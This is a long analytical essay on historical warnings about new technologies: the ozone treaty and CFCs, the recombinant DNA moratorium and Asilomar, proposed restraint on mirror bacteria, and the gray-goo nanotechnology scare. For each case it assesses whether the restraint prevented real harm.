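Even a country that gains by cutting CFCs alone needs a treaty to change what other countries do. Without one, CFC factories could have moved to countries without limits. The Montreal Protocol addresses this by banning members from trading CFCs, and products that contain them such as refrigerators, with countries outside it. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, with DuPont making about a quarter, and nearly all of these companies were in countries that joined early. A country that stayed out would therefore have lost both suppliers and export markets.

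The trade ban was a weaker threat to China and India, which had huge home markets and could make their own CFCs. They joined only after the London meeting set up a fund through which richer countries pay for the switch. In November 2026, according to the UN's Ozone Secretariat, members agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027–2029, just over half of it in new contributions.

### Whether DuPont's interests explain the change

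Some historians and economists credit commercial interests. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that DuPont had good business reasons to support a ban. CFCs were a cheap commodity with many makers and thin profits. DuPont was well placed in the race to develop substitutes, which it could sell at much higher prices if a ban left customers no choice.

The profit to be made from substitutes probably explains why DuPont changed sides when it did, and why American industry accepted an international agreement. But that profit depended on regulation. DuPont had cut back its research on substitutes around 1981, when new limits seemed unlikely, and stepped it up again in 1986, when they seemed likely. The new chemicals cost several times as much as CFCs, so few customers would have bought them voluntarily. On 4 March 1988, nearly six months after the United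 States signed the treaty, DuPont's chairman told senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. Eleven days later a scientific panel reported that ozone had also fallen by 1.7% to 3% over much of the northern hemisphere, and before the end of the month DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

DuPont's interests also cannot explain why its competitors stopped making CFCs, or why so many customers switched to alternatives that DuPont did not sell. Electronics firms, for example, learned to clean circuit boards with water, or to solder them in ways that made cleaning unnecessary.

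The best evidence that substitutes were not enough came 30 years later, in 2018, when Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that CFC-11 was disappearing from the air more slowly than expected. Emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, after 2012, although reported production was close to zero. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found Chinese foam makers who openly said they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper. Matthew Rigby and colleagues used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level.

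Some manufacturers thus returned to CFCs decades after good substitutes became available, and stopped when the authorities enforced the ban. Detection depended partly on where the instruments happened to be. At the November 2026 meeting, members discussed adding monitoring stations in regions that have few, but the Ozone Secretariat reports they could not agree on the terms.

### The world without the treaty

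Newman and colleagues used a model in which the chemistry, temperature and winds of the stratosphere affect one another. In their simulation, production of CFCs and related gases grew by 3% a year from 1974, and the world lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. Ozone holes over both poles lasted all year. In the 2050s the air high above the tropics became cold enough for the kind of reactions that cause the Antarctic hole, and ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere fell almost to zero within about five years. By 2060 the sunburning radiation reaching the northern mid-latitudes in summer had more than doubled.

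The simulation's result depends heavily on the growth rate. At 3% a year, production in 2065 would be nearly 15 times what it was in 1974. Production grew faster than that in the 1960s, but production of the two main CFCs was no higher in the early 1980s than in 1974, because spray-can use had fallen. Starting the growth in 1974 removes the American ban and the shoppers' reaction as well as the treaty. The simulation therefore shows what would have happened if nobody had responded to Molina and Rowland, which is a much bigger change to history than leaving the Montreal Protocol unsigned.

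Looking at a shorter period reduces this problem because a wrong growth rate has less time to compound. Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues calculated in 2015 that without the protocol the Antarctic hole would have been 40% larger by 2013, and that a deep hole would have opened over the Arctic in the cold spring of 2011. These losses are far smaller than two thirds of the world's ozone, but much more certain.

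Paul Young and colleagues (2021), in *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink*, estimated how the extra ultraviolet light would have affected plants by feeding the radiation from a simulation in which CFCs again grew by 3% a year into a model of plant growth and carbon storage. In the model, damaged plants absorbed less carbon dioxide. By the last two decades of this century, plants and soils held 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon, enough to warm the world by a further 0.5–1.0°C. CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, and in the same simulation they added about 1.7°C directly.

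The range for the plants is wide because few experiments have exposed them to so much ultraviolet light, and it may still be too narrow. The direct warming is better established. According to an analysis quoted by IISD, a think tank that reports on environmental negotiations, the original treaty will avert up to 1°C of warming by 2050.

### Recovery, and the harm that happened

Countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The gases leave the air slowly. Since 2000, their level in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen by about a third relative to the level before the ozone hole appeared, according to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the UN's World Meteorological Organization. Ozone is expected to return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere,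 according to the 2022 UN assessment, the latest full edition before the one due in 2026.

The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of whether the ozone layer is recovering. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), and the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes the difference to an unusually strong polar vortex in 2026. The 2026 hole averaged 25 million square kilometres, and Newman estimated that it would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger with the chlorine and bromine levels of 2000.

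The treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up in making other products, which may delay the ozone layer's recovery. Negotiators allowed this use because they expected it to decline and only about 0.5% of the chemicals to leak. According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), a study in *Nature Communications* found that this use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6% of the chemicals escape. At current rates, the leaks would set back recovery in the middle latitudes by about seven years.

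Some of the predicted harm did happen. A hole still opens over Antarctica every spring, and people in much of the world have lived with slightly thinner ozone since the 1980s. In the preface to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), the agency's director expected this ozone loss to cause thousands of extra skin cancers over the following 50 years. Action in 1974 would have prevented many of them.

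### Verdict

The catastrophe did not happen because governments restricted the industry, and substitutes made the restrictions affordable. The warning was a genuine self-defeating prediction, because it prompted those restrictions.

Without the Montreal Protocol, the United States would probably still have cut its own CFC use, since it stood to gain so much, and some European countries would have followed. Production would probably have grown elsewhere, especially in China and India as their people bought refrigerators. The ozone layer would have become much thinner than it did. It probably would not have lost two thirds of its ozone, because governments were unlikely to let holes open over both poles for decades without acting. But CFCs last so long that acting 20 years later would have meant many more years of damage.

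Without substitutes, governments could still have removed CFCs from most spray cans, but giving up refrigeration would have been much harder. The treaty would probably have been weaker and slower, and more countries would have cheated or stayed out. This is a reason to be cautious about treating the treaty as a model for other technologies, including AI.

Luck also helped. Bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine, and Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that industry might have developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs. Crutzen thought this would have caused a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in all seasons during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to explain it. Restraint worked because the warning happened to come long enough before the worst of the harm.

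## Recombinant DNA and the fear of new epidemics

In July 1974, a month after Molina and Rowland published their warning about CFCs, eleven American molecular biologists asked scientists around the world to stop some of their experiments. They feared that moving genes between organisms might create a germ that would escape and start an epidemic. The biologists had nothing comparable to the laboratory evidence that chlorine destroys ozone, and they wanted a pause to find out whether the danger was real.

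### What biologists could suddenly do

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different organisms. Many bacteria carry small loops of DNA, called plasmids, besides their main chromosome. A biologist can cut plasmids open with an enzyme and mix them with pieces of, say, frog DNA cut in the same way. Some of the loops close again with a piece of frog DNA inside. The biologist then puts one of these loops into a bacterium. The bacterium copies the loop every time it divides, so one cell soon becomes billions that all carry the frog DNA.

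Talbot explains in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* that the foreign DNA is usually one gene or less and increases the bacterium's DNA by less than a thousandth.

Most laboratories put these loops into *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), which also lives in the human gut. If a strain with a dangerous gene escaped, it might settle in people's intestines and spread from person to person. Biologists worried most about genes from tumour viruses and genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study of how scientists handled the risk, also lists a fear that gut bacteria might gain the ability to digest cellulose, the plant fibre that people cannot break down.

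### From a telephone call to a moratorium

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was studying SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His student Janet Mertz planned to put SV40 DNA into a plasmid that would multiply in *E. coli*, as *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts. In June 1971 she described the plan at a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and on 28 June Robert Pollack, one of the teachers, telephoned Berg to object. Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition", according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), a history by the official who ran the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) during most of the controversy.

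SV40 had already reached people by accident, because manufacturers grew poliovirus for vaccines in monkey kidney cells and some batches also contained SV40. By 1973 cancer rates appeared unchanged in the records of several million vaccinated people, but nobody had yet done a thorough study. Pollack's call annoyed Berg, but he consulted colleagues and postponed the experiment that autumn. He later wrote that the group had decided to wait "until we could be sure that the risk was nonexistent".

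By 1973 gene splicing had become easy. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen were using an enzyme that leaves matching "sticky" ends on every piece of DNA it cuts, so pieces from any two organisms will join. After Boyer described the work at a conference that June, the participants voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the risks, and the Academy turned to Berg. He had given up his own tumour-virus experiment, but according to Time's *Doomsday*, some of the scientists now requesting plasmids planned the same kind of experiment.

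In July 1974, Berg's committee published its letter asking scientists to defer experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, or that would join the DNA of animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. The committee acknowledged that some worthwhile research might have to be postponed or abandoned. It could not enforce the request, and many scientists resented it, but as far as anyone knows every laboratory complied.

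### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, to decide whether to resume the experiments. Sixteen journalists attended. Few of the scientists knew much about infectious disease. When one panel proposed elaborate restrictions, the British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson asked which of its members had handled organisms that cause epidemics, and they sheepishly admitted they had too little experience. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted to end the pause without such restrictions.

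On the third evening, the law professor Roger Dworkin frightened the scientists by explaining their legal liability if an experiment hurt someone. The organisers stayed up that night to write a statement, and the next morning almost everyone voted for it. Four or five people, including Watson and Cohen, voted against it.

The statement allowed most experiments to resume, with precautions matched to a rough guess at the risk, and kept a few on hold. One of the organisers, Sydney Brenner, had argued for "biological containment", which meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. In the summer of 1976 NIH turned these ideas into detailed guidelines that set a minimum level of physical containment (P1 to P4) and biological containment (EK1 to EK3) for every permitted type of experiment. Talbot and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers'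 Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describe these requirements.

| Level | What it required |
|---|---|
| P1 | The ordinary practices of a hospital microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Some extra precautions, such as safety cabinets for certain steps |
| P3 | Air pressure that keeps air flowing into the laboratory, not out |
| P4 | Airtight cabinets with built-in gloves, airlocks, and showers on the way out |
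| EK1 | K-12, a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* that is unlikely to colonise the human bowel |
| EK2 | K-12 weakened so that about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside |
| EK3 | An EK2 strain that had also passed feeding tests in animals |

A millilitre of dense culture contains about a billion bacteria, so someone who spilled that much of an EK2 strain would expect about ten to survive.

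NIH paid for most of the American research in this field and could withhold money from anyone who broke the guidelines. It had no such power over companies, but Grace found that they followed the guidelines anyway, and more rigorously than most universities did.

### Cambridge and Congress

The public debate grew angrier after Asilomar. In the summer of 1976 opponents packed a hearing in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wanted to do recombinant DNA research. One protester's sign read "No recombination without representation!", according to Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI*. The city council called for a six-month halt to all P3 and P4 work and appointed a board of residents to study the question. Its members included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business, and none had known anything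 about recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions. The council agreed in February 1977.

Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA that year and heard more than 100 witnesses. They could not agree on the details, and no bill reached the floor of either chamber. Scientists had also lobbied against legislation. In a letter to a colleague that September, Berg (1977) enclosed four drafts of a joint public statement and reported hearing that Senator Edward Kennedy was withdrawing the leading Senate bill. Berg thought the push for legislation might end if the Academy could also be persuaded to oppose it.

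By then Berg thought the original fears were exaggerated. Because scientists now had a strong interest in saying so, their change of mind is weaker evidence than the experiments behind it.

### The tests that changed minds

Some reassuring evidence was available early. At Asilomar, Anderson and William Smith presented experiments indicating that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. Fredrickson writes that the debate moved too fast for people to absorb such findings. In June 1977 specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not make it cause disease. To cause an epidemic, a gut bacterium has to attach to the intestine, resist the body's defences and spread to other people. These abilities depend on many genes working together, and one added gene could not restore them all to K-12,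 which had been living in laboratories since the 1920s.

Roy Curtiss, an American microbiologist, responded to the 1974 letter with a 16-page memorandum calling for tighter restrictions. He then led the work on the first EK2 strain, and by 1977 he had concluded that ordinary K-12 experiments posed no danger to the public. Grace reports that the weakened EK2 strains later proved hardier than their designers had believed, which made them less reliable as protection, but K-12 was already harmless without the extra weakening.

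The most direct test used polyoma, a tumour virus that readily infects mice. Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and their colleagues at NIH put the virus's entire DNA into *E. coli*, then fed the bacteria to mice or injected the mice with them. None of the mice became infected. The team also put the DNA into a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. The most infectious of these constructs was at least ten million times less infectious than polyoma. Splicing the virus's DNA into bacteria had therefore made it far less dangerous, and researchers had already been handling tumour viruses on open benches for years.

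The results appeared in 1979. Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon questioned in *Nature* whether such experiments had covered all the risks. Their doubt was reasonable, because the team had tested only one virus, and its experiments could not show what would happen if bacteria acquired genes for a toxin or drug resistance.

Other discoveries also showed that those dangers were less likely than feared. In 1977 biologists found that most animal genes contain long interruptions, which animal cells edit out before making a protein. Bacteria cannot do this editing, so one that picked up a random piece of animal DNA would rarely make anything from it. Scientists can deliberately work around this, as they did when they made bacteria produce human insulin, but it is unlikely to happen by accident.

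Organisms also turned out to swap genes without human help. In *The recombinant DNA controversy*, Berg and Singer (1995) note that this discovery largely ended the fear that moving DNA between species would upset evolution. The long history of natural gene swapping is reassuring in the same way as the cosmic rays in the collider case, but it is less conclusive, because a laboratory can choose a particular gene and make sure it works in its new host, which seldom happens in nature.

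NIH first substantially relaxed its restrictions in December 1978, when it lowered the containment levels for most experiments and exempted the safest. It then revised the rules about every three months. The polyoma papers came out too late to explain the December changes, although officials may have already known the results because NIH's own scientists had done the work. The Falmouth meeting probably mattered more. By 1995, according to Berg and Singer, most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated, and good high schools taught some of them.

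### Whether the precautions would have worked

Grace concluded that the moratorium had held everywhere and that the dangers were "close to non-existent". It is much less clear whether the precautions would have stopped a real danger. In Grace's hypothetical example, dangerous organisms escape from laboratories about once a month, and better procedures halve the rate. This prevents half the harm if the organisms cause a brief stomach ache, but if a single escape would destroy civilisation, it delays the destruction by about a month.

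The scientists could have responded to worse news by moving experiments into stricter categories, and they had already put some off limits. Grace doubts that they would have shut down a large part of their field because of a suspicion. Many wanted to get on with their own work and keep outsiders from regulating it, and a sizeable minority thought that nobody should ever constrain science. Berg and others noticed that people tended to see risks in everyone's experiments except their own. But 150 such people did agree to burdensome rules with almost no evidence of danger, so they might well have accepted harsher ones if the evidence had been strong.

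### Whether caution was reasonable

Twenty years later, Berg and Singer judged that the scientists who had seen no risk were right. Researchers had by then done millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. But Berg and Singer did not regret the pause. They thought scientists had gained from their openness, because officials trusted them enough to relax the rules as knowledge improved.

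Fredrickson argued that this safety record should not count against the people at Asilomar, who could not have known about it. They knew, however, that many newcomers to the field had little training in handling microbes. Some still moved cultures by sucking them into glass tubes, with only a cotton plug between the liquid and their mouths. The participants also knew that SV40 had contaminated polio vaccine unnoticed years earlier.

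Bacteriologists also had good reasons to expect no epidemic. They knew that mutant strains are usually weak, and one of them, Bernard Davis, reasoned that bacteria carrying useless foreign genes would be outcompeted by natural strains. The Harvard Crimson's *Darwin Pasteur and the Andromeda Strain* set out his argument for general readers in 1977. The argument was not proof, since a gene for drug resistance is useful to a bacterium in a hospital.

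A small chance of disaster was enough to justify a short pause. Suppose that an expert in 1974 had put the probability of an epidemic that would kill a million people at one in 10,000. That amounts to 100 expected deaths, too many to justify doing a few kinds of experiment seven months earlier. Keeping strict rules until the end of 1978 is harder to defend. The rules slowed research on useful medicines, and a few more specialists in infectious disease at Asilomar might have brought the Falmouth conclusions forward by a year or two. Some delay was still hard to avoid, because scientists feared the experiments that could settle the question, including the polyoma tests, which NIH ran in a P4 laboratory.

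Another complaint is that the conference's scope was too narrow. During the meeting, the group Science for the People circulated an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate the work wisely alone. The historian Sheldon Krimsky later criticised the organisers for considering only the experiments that scientists wanted to do and ignoring commercial uses and misuse. The organisers had deliberately left out biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans. Berg and Singer explain that time was short and these applications seemed remote. Berg and his fellow organiser David Baltimore both believed that the meeting succeeded because it kept to scientific questions.

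They were probably right that a broader agenda would have prevented agreement in four days. But the Soviet Union was then starting a secret weapons programme that would use the new genetics, so the danger was less remote than it seemed. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that scientists can agree on how to prevent accidents in their own laboratories, but it provides none that they can control what others do with their discoveries.

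### Mirror-image bacteria

In December 2024 another group of biologists called for restraint, this time before anyone could create the organism they feared, a mirror bacterium. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right gloves. Life on Earth uses only one form of each. Its proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and its DNA contains right-handed sugars. Chemists can already make some mirror-image proteins and DNA. A mirror bacterium would be a living cell made entirely of mirror-image molecules.

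Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules. The group's concern, summarised in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), is that mirror bacteria could evade those defences and cause disease in people, animals and plants. The viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might not be able to attack them either. According to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*, 38 scientists gave the warning. They published a 299-page technical report along with an article in *Science*. They write that they cannot rule out lethal infections across "a substantial fraction of plant and animal species", a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*.

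A mirror bacterium might still fail to thrive, because much of the available food would have the wrong handedness, leaving it dependent on scarcer nutrients that have no handedness. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* counters that the lack of natural enemies might make up for scarce food, and that engineers could modify the bacteria to digest ordinary nutrients.

The evidence that reassured people about recombinant DNA is not available for mirror bacteria. An altered K-12 is more than 99.9% familiar, whereas every handed molecule in a mirror bacterium would be the mirror image of its natural form. As far as anyone knows, mirror bacteria have never existed in nature, so there is no long natural record to study. Nor can anyone repeat the polyoma experiment with a mirror bacterium without first building one. Tests on separate mirror molecules offer some support for the warning, since the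 body's enzymes struggle to break down mirror proteins, but they cannot show how a whole cell would fare in soil or in a lung.

Researchers give up much less by waiting than they did in 1974, because no experiment is ready to run. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* describes the technology as not feasible at present and, by some estimates, more than ten years away. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), published by the think tank RAND in November, gives a range of ten to 30 years. Some of the scientists who issued the warning had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it, and they believe nobody is now trying to make mirror bacteria.

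Late in 2026 this restraint is still mostly voluntary. Hundreds of scientists, officials and others backed safeguards at meetings in Paris and at Asilomar itself, but the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) found that governments still needed to commit to policies. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, urge the United States to start work on laws and treaties now because these take so long. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that prevention is proving harder than it sounds. One difficulty is deciding where research should stop. Mirror molecules may make good medicines because they last longer in the body, but better tools for producing them would also bring scientists closer to making a mirror cell.

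### Verdict

Recombinant DNA caused no epidemic because the warning's premise was false. Adding a gene or two to a laboratory strain of *E. coli* does not produce a germ that can spread among people. Without the moratorium and guidelines, scientists would have done the deferred experiments in 1974 and 1975, some of them carelessly, and almost certainly nobody outside the laboratories would have fallen ill. The prediction was therefore not self-defeating, even though people acted on it.

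The restraint let scientists find out safely that they had been wrong. It also improved laboratory habits, which was useful anyway because ordinary germs do escape. In 1978 a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox after the virus escaped from a university laboratory.

The choice of K-12 was partly lucky, since biologists had adopted it for convenience long before they worried about safety. The fears would have been harder to dismiss if they had used a strain that thrived in the human gut. Berg's committee had been wrong about harmless bacteria, but an added gene can make an already dangerous virus worse. In 2001 Australian researchers trying to make mice infertile added a single mouse gene to mousepox, a virus that causes disease in mice. To their surprise, the new virus killed mice that normally resist the disease, and many that had been vaccinated.

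If the original danger had been real, the moratorium would probably have given scientists time to discover it. A permanent ban would have been much harder to sustain. Berg believed that the prospect of commercial products eventually ended interest in banning the research, and by 1976 investors were already founding companies to sell such products.

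## Self-replicating nanomachines, or "gray goo"

In 1986 the American engineer K. Eric Drexler warned that engineers might one day build machines that copy themselves, as the bacteria in the recombinant DNA scare already did. His book *Engines of Creation* proposed the molecular assembler, a device smaller than a living cell that would build objects by pressing molecules together in exactly the right places. An assembler able to build almost anything could also build another assembler. If assemblers escaped and could feed on whatever they found outdoors, Drexler wrote, they might "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". People came to call this scenario gray goo.

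### The replication arithmetic

*Engines of Creation 2.0* (Drexler, 2006), an anniversary edition, reprints the original design. An assembler looks like a box with a stubby robot arm about a hundred atoms long. A molecular tape carries the instructions, like punched paper tape. Conveyors bring in molecules, and the arm presses each one into place so that it bonds. A machine that copies itself would also need extra arms, a tape reader, chemical processors and a simple computer. Drexler estimated the total at under 150 million atoms, then assumed a billion to be safe. At a million atoms a second, about as fast as the quickest enzymes process molecules, the machine would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or roughly 17 minutes.

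If a machine copies itself in 1,000 seconds and every copy does the same, the number of machines doubles every 1,000 seconds. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, enough for 36 doublings, so one machine would become 2<sup>36</sup>, or about 69 billion. Working alone, the first machine would make only 36 copies in that time. If the doubling continued, the machines would outweigh the Earth in less than two days.

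Drexler imagined his replicator floating in a bottle of chemicals, and he added that the chemicals would run out long before then. A billion carbon atoms weigh about 2 × 10<sup>-17</sup> kilograms, so a kilogram of chemicals would be gone after about 55 doublings, or 15 hours. Popular versions soon left out the bottle. In a 1987 retelling by the computer magazine Compute!, the replicators build their offspring from "air or mud".

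In the natural environment, a replicator would have to find its own energy and materials. Robert Freitas, a researcher at Zyvex, a Texas company founded to develop assemblers, examined the possible sources in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000). He noted that most rocks have already reacted with oxygen and contain little usable energy. Living things are a much better source, holding about 100 million joules per square metre of land, ten times what sunlight supplies in a working day. They also contain carbon, the main ingredient of Drexler's diamond-like machines. But they are only about 23% carbon, so the machines could never weigh more than about a quarter of what they consumed. Some designs also contained 40 times as much sulphur by weight as living matter does, so collecting enough of it could make copying 40 times slower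 unless the designers found a way to use less.

The arithmetic also holds only if every copy works. If an assembler misplaces one atom in a billion, about 37% of billion-atom copies will be perfect. If it misplaces one in 100 million, only about one copy in 22,000 will be perfect. Many errors would be harmless, and spare parts could make up for others, but a replicator would still need extraordinary accuracy or some way to find and fix its mistakes. Cells copy their DNA with about that accuracy, but they need several kinds of enzyme to check and repair it.

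### Heat as a speed limit

Freitas's main finding concerned waste heat, a limit on self-replicating machines that is harder to avoid than the time they take to spread. A machine that copied itself every 100 seconds could in principle convert all life on Earth in about two hours. Wind would take about a month to carry such machines around the world from one place, but releasing them at 10,000 well-spaced sites could cut that to six hours.

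Following an estimate by Drexler, Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of machinery would give off about 100 million joules. The Earth has about 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> kilograms of living matter, so converting it all would release up to 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> joules. The planet can lose that heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates faster only if it gets warmer. In Freitas's simplified model, an Earth 4°C warmer radiates about 10<sup>16</sup> watts more. At that extra rate, shedding the heat would take 5 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or about 20 months. Goo that spread faster would heat the planet more, and satellites would detect it sooner.

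The 20-month figure is rough. It includes heat for every kilogram of living matter, but Freitas estimates that only about a quarter could become machines. Counting only that quarter gives about five months, still far longer than a few days.

The result depends much more on the machines' efficiency. Drexler thought the machines might in theory give off only a thousandth as much heat, which would cut the time from 20 months to 14 hours. Freitas replied that no known design came close, and that plants, after billions of years of evolution, still use about 38 million joules to capture a kilogram of carbon.

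Heat also gives little protection against machines that float in the air and use sunlight and carbon dioxide to copy themselves. Freitas calculated that this "gray dust" could go from dimming the Sun by 1%, which instruments can detect, to blocking it completely in three and a half hours. More sensitive dust monitors might give earlier warning. As a defence, he proposed launching 88 kilograms of tiny robots with nets from each of a million sites, which would work only if the defenders had mastered nanotechnology first. The heat calculation is therefore good evidence against machines eating the living world within days, but it does not show that every self-copying machine is safe. Freitas called for an immediate international moratorium on machines that could forage and copy themselves.

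### The alarm spreads

Gray goo reached a much wider audience in April 2000, when Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. Joy argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were dangerous in ways nuclear weapons were not, because their products could copy themselves and small groups could make them without rare materials or large facilities. He wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous research. He also warned that a nanotechnological shield might malfunction and attack the living things it was meant to protect.

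Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, replied that a ban would fail and would mainly hold back the responsible groups who might develop defences. This worry is fair when many people are close to building a technology, but weaker when nobody knows how to build it, because there is then plenty of time to agree on rules. The Foresight Institute, co-founded by Drexler, had already drawn up voluntary safety guidelines, which Freitas and Merkle trace to workshops it held with a sister institute.

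In January 2003 the ETC Group, a Canadian organisation that had campaigned against genetically modified crops, called on governments to stop all research on molecular manufacturing, according to Semiconductor Digest (2003). It also wanted a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials, such as the particles in some sunscreens. Newspapers focused on gray goo after learning that Prince Charles had read the group's report. But ETC Group's *Nanotech and the Precautionary Prince* (2003) pointed out that only four of the report's 80 pages dealt with molecular manufacturing. The campaigners were more worried about toxic particles and "green goo", meaning engineered living things, and by 2004 they were calling gray goo a red herring.

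The British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology. Their report, published in July 2004, found no evidence that anyone would develop self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future. It rejected a general moratorium and concentrated on nanoparticles, which companies were already selling. Regulators also concentrated on nanoparticles. The New Atlantis' *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* describes their health and environmental effects as the one issue on which broad agreement was forming.

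Drexler had meanwhile changed his mind about the design. In the June 2004 paper "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued that useful manufacturing did not require free-living replicators, and that a factory the size of a desktop appliance would be simpler and more efficient. It could make parts for a second factory, so production could still grow exponentially, but each factory would stay in place and need a supply of purified chemicals, power and instructions. The paper's press release, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), conceded that the laws of physics allow runaway replicators.

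This is a strong argument that gray goo would not arise by accident. A manufacturing fault would not enable a car to refuel itself from tree sap, and it would be no more likely to make a desktop factory feed on grass. The argument does not apply to someone who deliberately builds a foraging machine. Drexler later blamed the scare on people who had misread *Engines of Creation*, which explains that sensibly designed replicators would depend on special materials. The misreading is understandable, because Drexler also warned in the book that replicating assemblers "pose basic threats to people and to life on Earth".

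### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The best-known scientific critic of assemblers was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, hollow molecules made of carbon. He had become interested in nanotechnology through reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991, but in *Scientific American* in 2001 he argued that assemblers were impossible. To place one atom, an assembler would also have to control the atoms around it, which would take many fingers. Because the fingers would be made of atoms too, they would be too fat to fit in the space. They would also be too sticky, because the atom would bond to the finger holding it and not come off.

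*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces four letters exchanged by the two men. Drexler answered that he had never proposed picking up single atoms. An assembler would hold a whole reactive molecule and move it to the right spot. The atoms in the molecule are already bonded to each other, so the assembler would not need fingers to hold each one. Enzymes do precise chemistry without fingers, and so do ribosomes, the structures in cells that make proteins.

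Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry. But he wrote that enzymes work only in water, so an assembler that used them could make wood, flesh and bone but not steel or silicon crystals. He also asked where the machine would get its enzymes and how it would detect damaged ones. He was wrong about water. Chemists had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes work in other liquids with hardly any water present, though that is still far from using them to make steel.

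Drexler then explained that his factories would contain no enzymes. In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift through a liquid and collide at random, but in Drexler's "machine-phase" chemistry, mechanical arms would bring molecules together and keep them away from anything else they might react with. If a reaction gave the wrong product, engineers would choose different molecules or positions, or make something else.

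Smalley considered this a fantasy. He argued that pushing two molecules together would produce a reaction, but usually not the intended one, because many atoms have to move in a coordinated way and a simple arm cannot guide them all. He had seen no convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably. He ended by accusing Drexler and the people around him of having "scared our children."

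The letters settled less than either side's supporters believed. Smalley's argument about fingers failed because it was aimed at a machine Drexler had not proposed. The Foresight Institute also emphasised Smalley's agreement that enzyme-like tools could do precise chemistry, but he had immediately gone on to argue that such tools could never build the machines Drexler wanted. The two men mainly disagreed about how many reactions an arm can control by position alone, and only experiments could answer that. In 2000 physicists had already used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to take molecules through every step of a simple organic reaction. In 2003 a Japanese team used a similar instrument to pull single silicon atoms out of a surface and put them back by mechanical force. But these were single operations in specialised laboratories, and Drexler's replicator needed a billion in a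 row.

### The official review and the money

In December 2003 Congress ordered a study of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves without outside guidance, as they do when ice forms. The National Research Council committee that carried it out also considered molecular manufacturing. Its report, *A Matter of Size* (2006), found that self-assembly already worked for materials and simple devices, but that it cannot correct errors, so faults become more likely as the number of parts grows. The report was more guarded about Drexler's factories. His calculations used accepted science, but many of the key ideas had no experimental support, and the tools needed to build the machines did not exist. The range of reactions, error rates, speed and efficiency that such systems might eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". The committee compared the work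 to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 study of space rockets and recommended funding experiments to test the theory.

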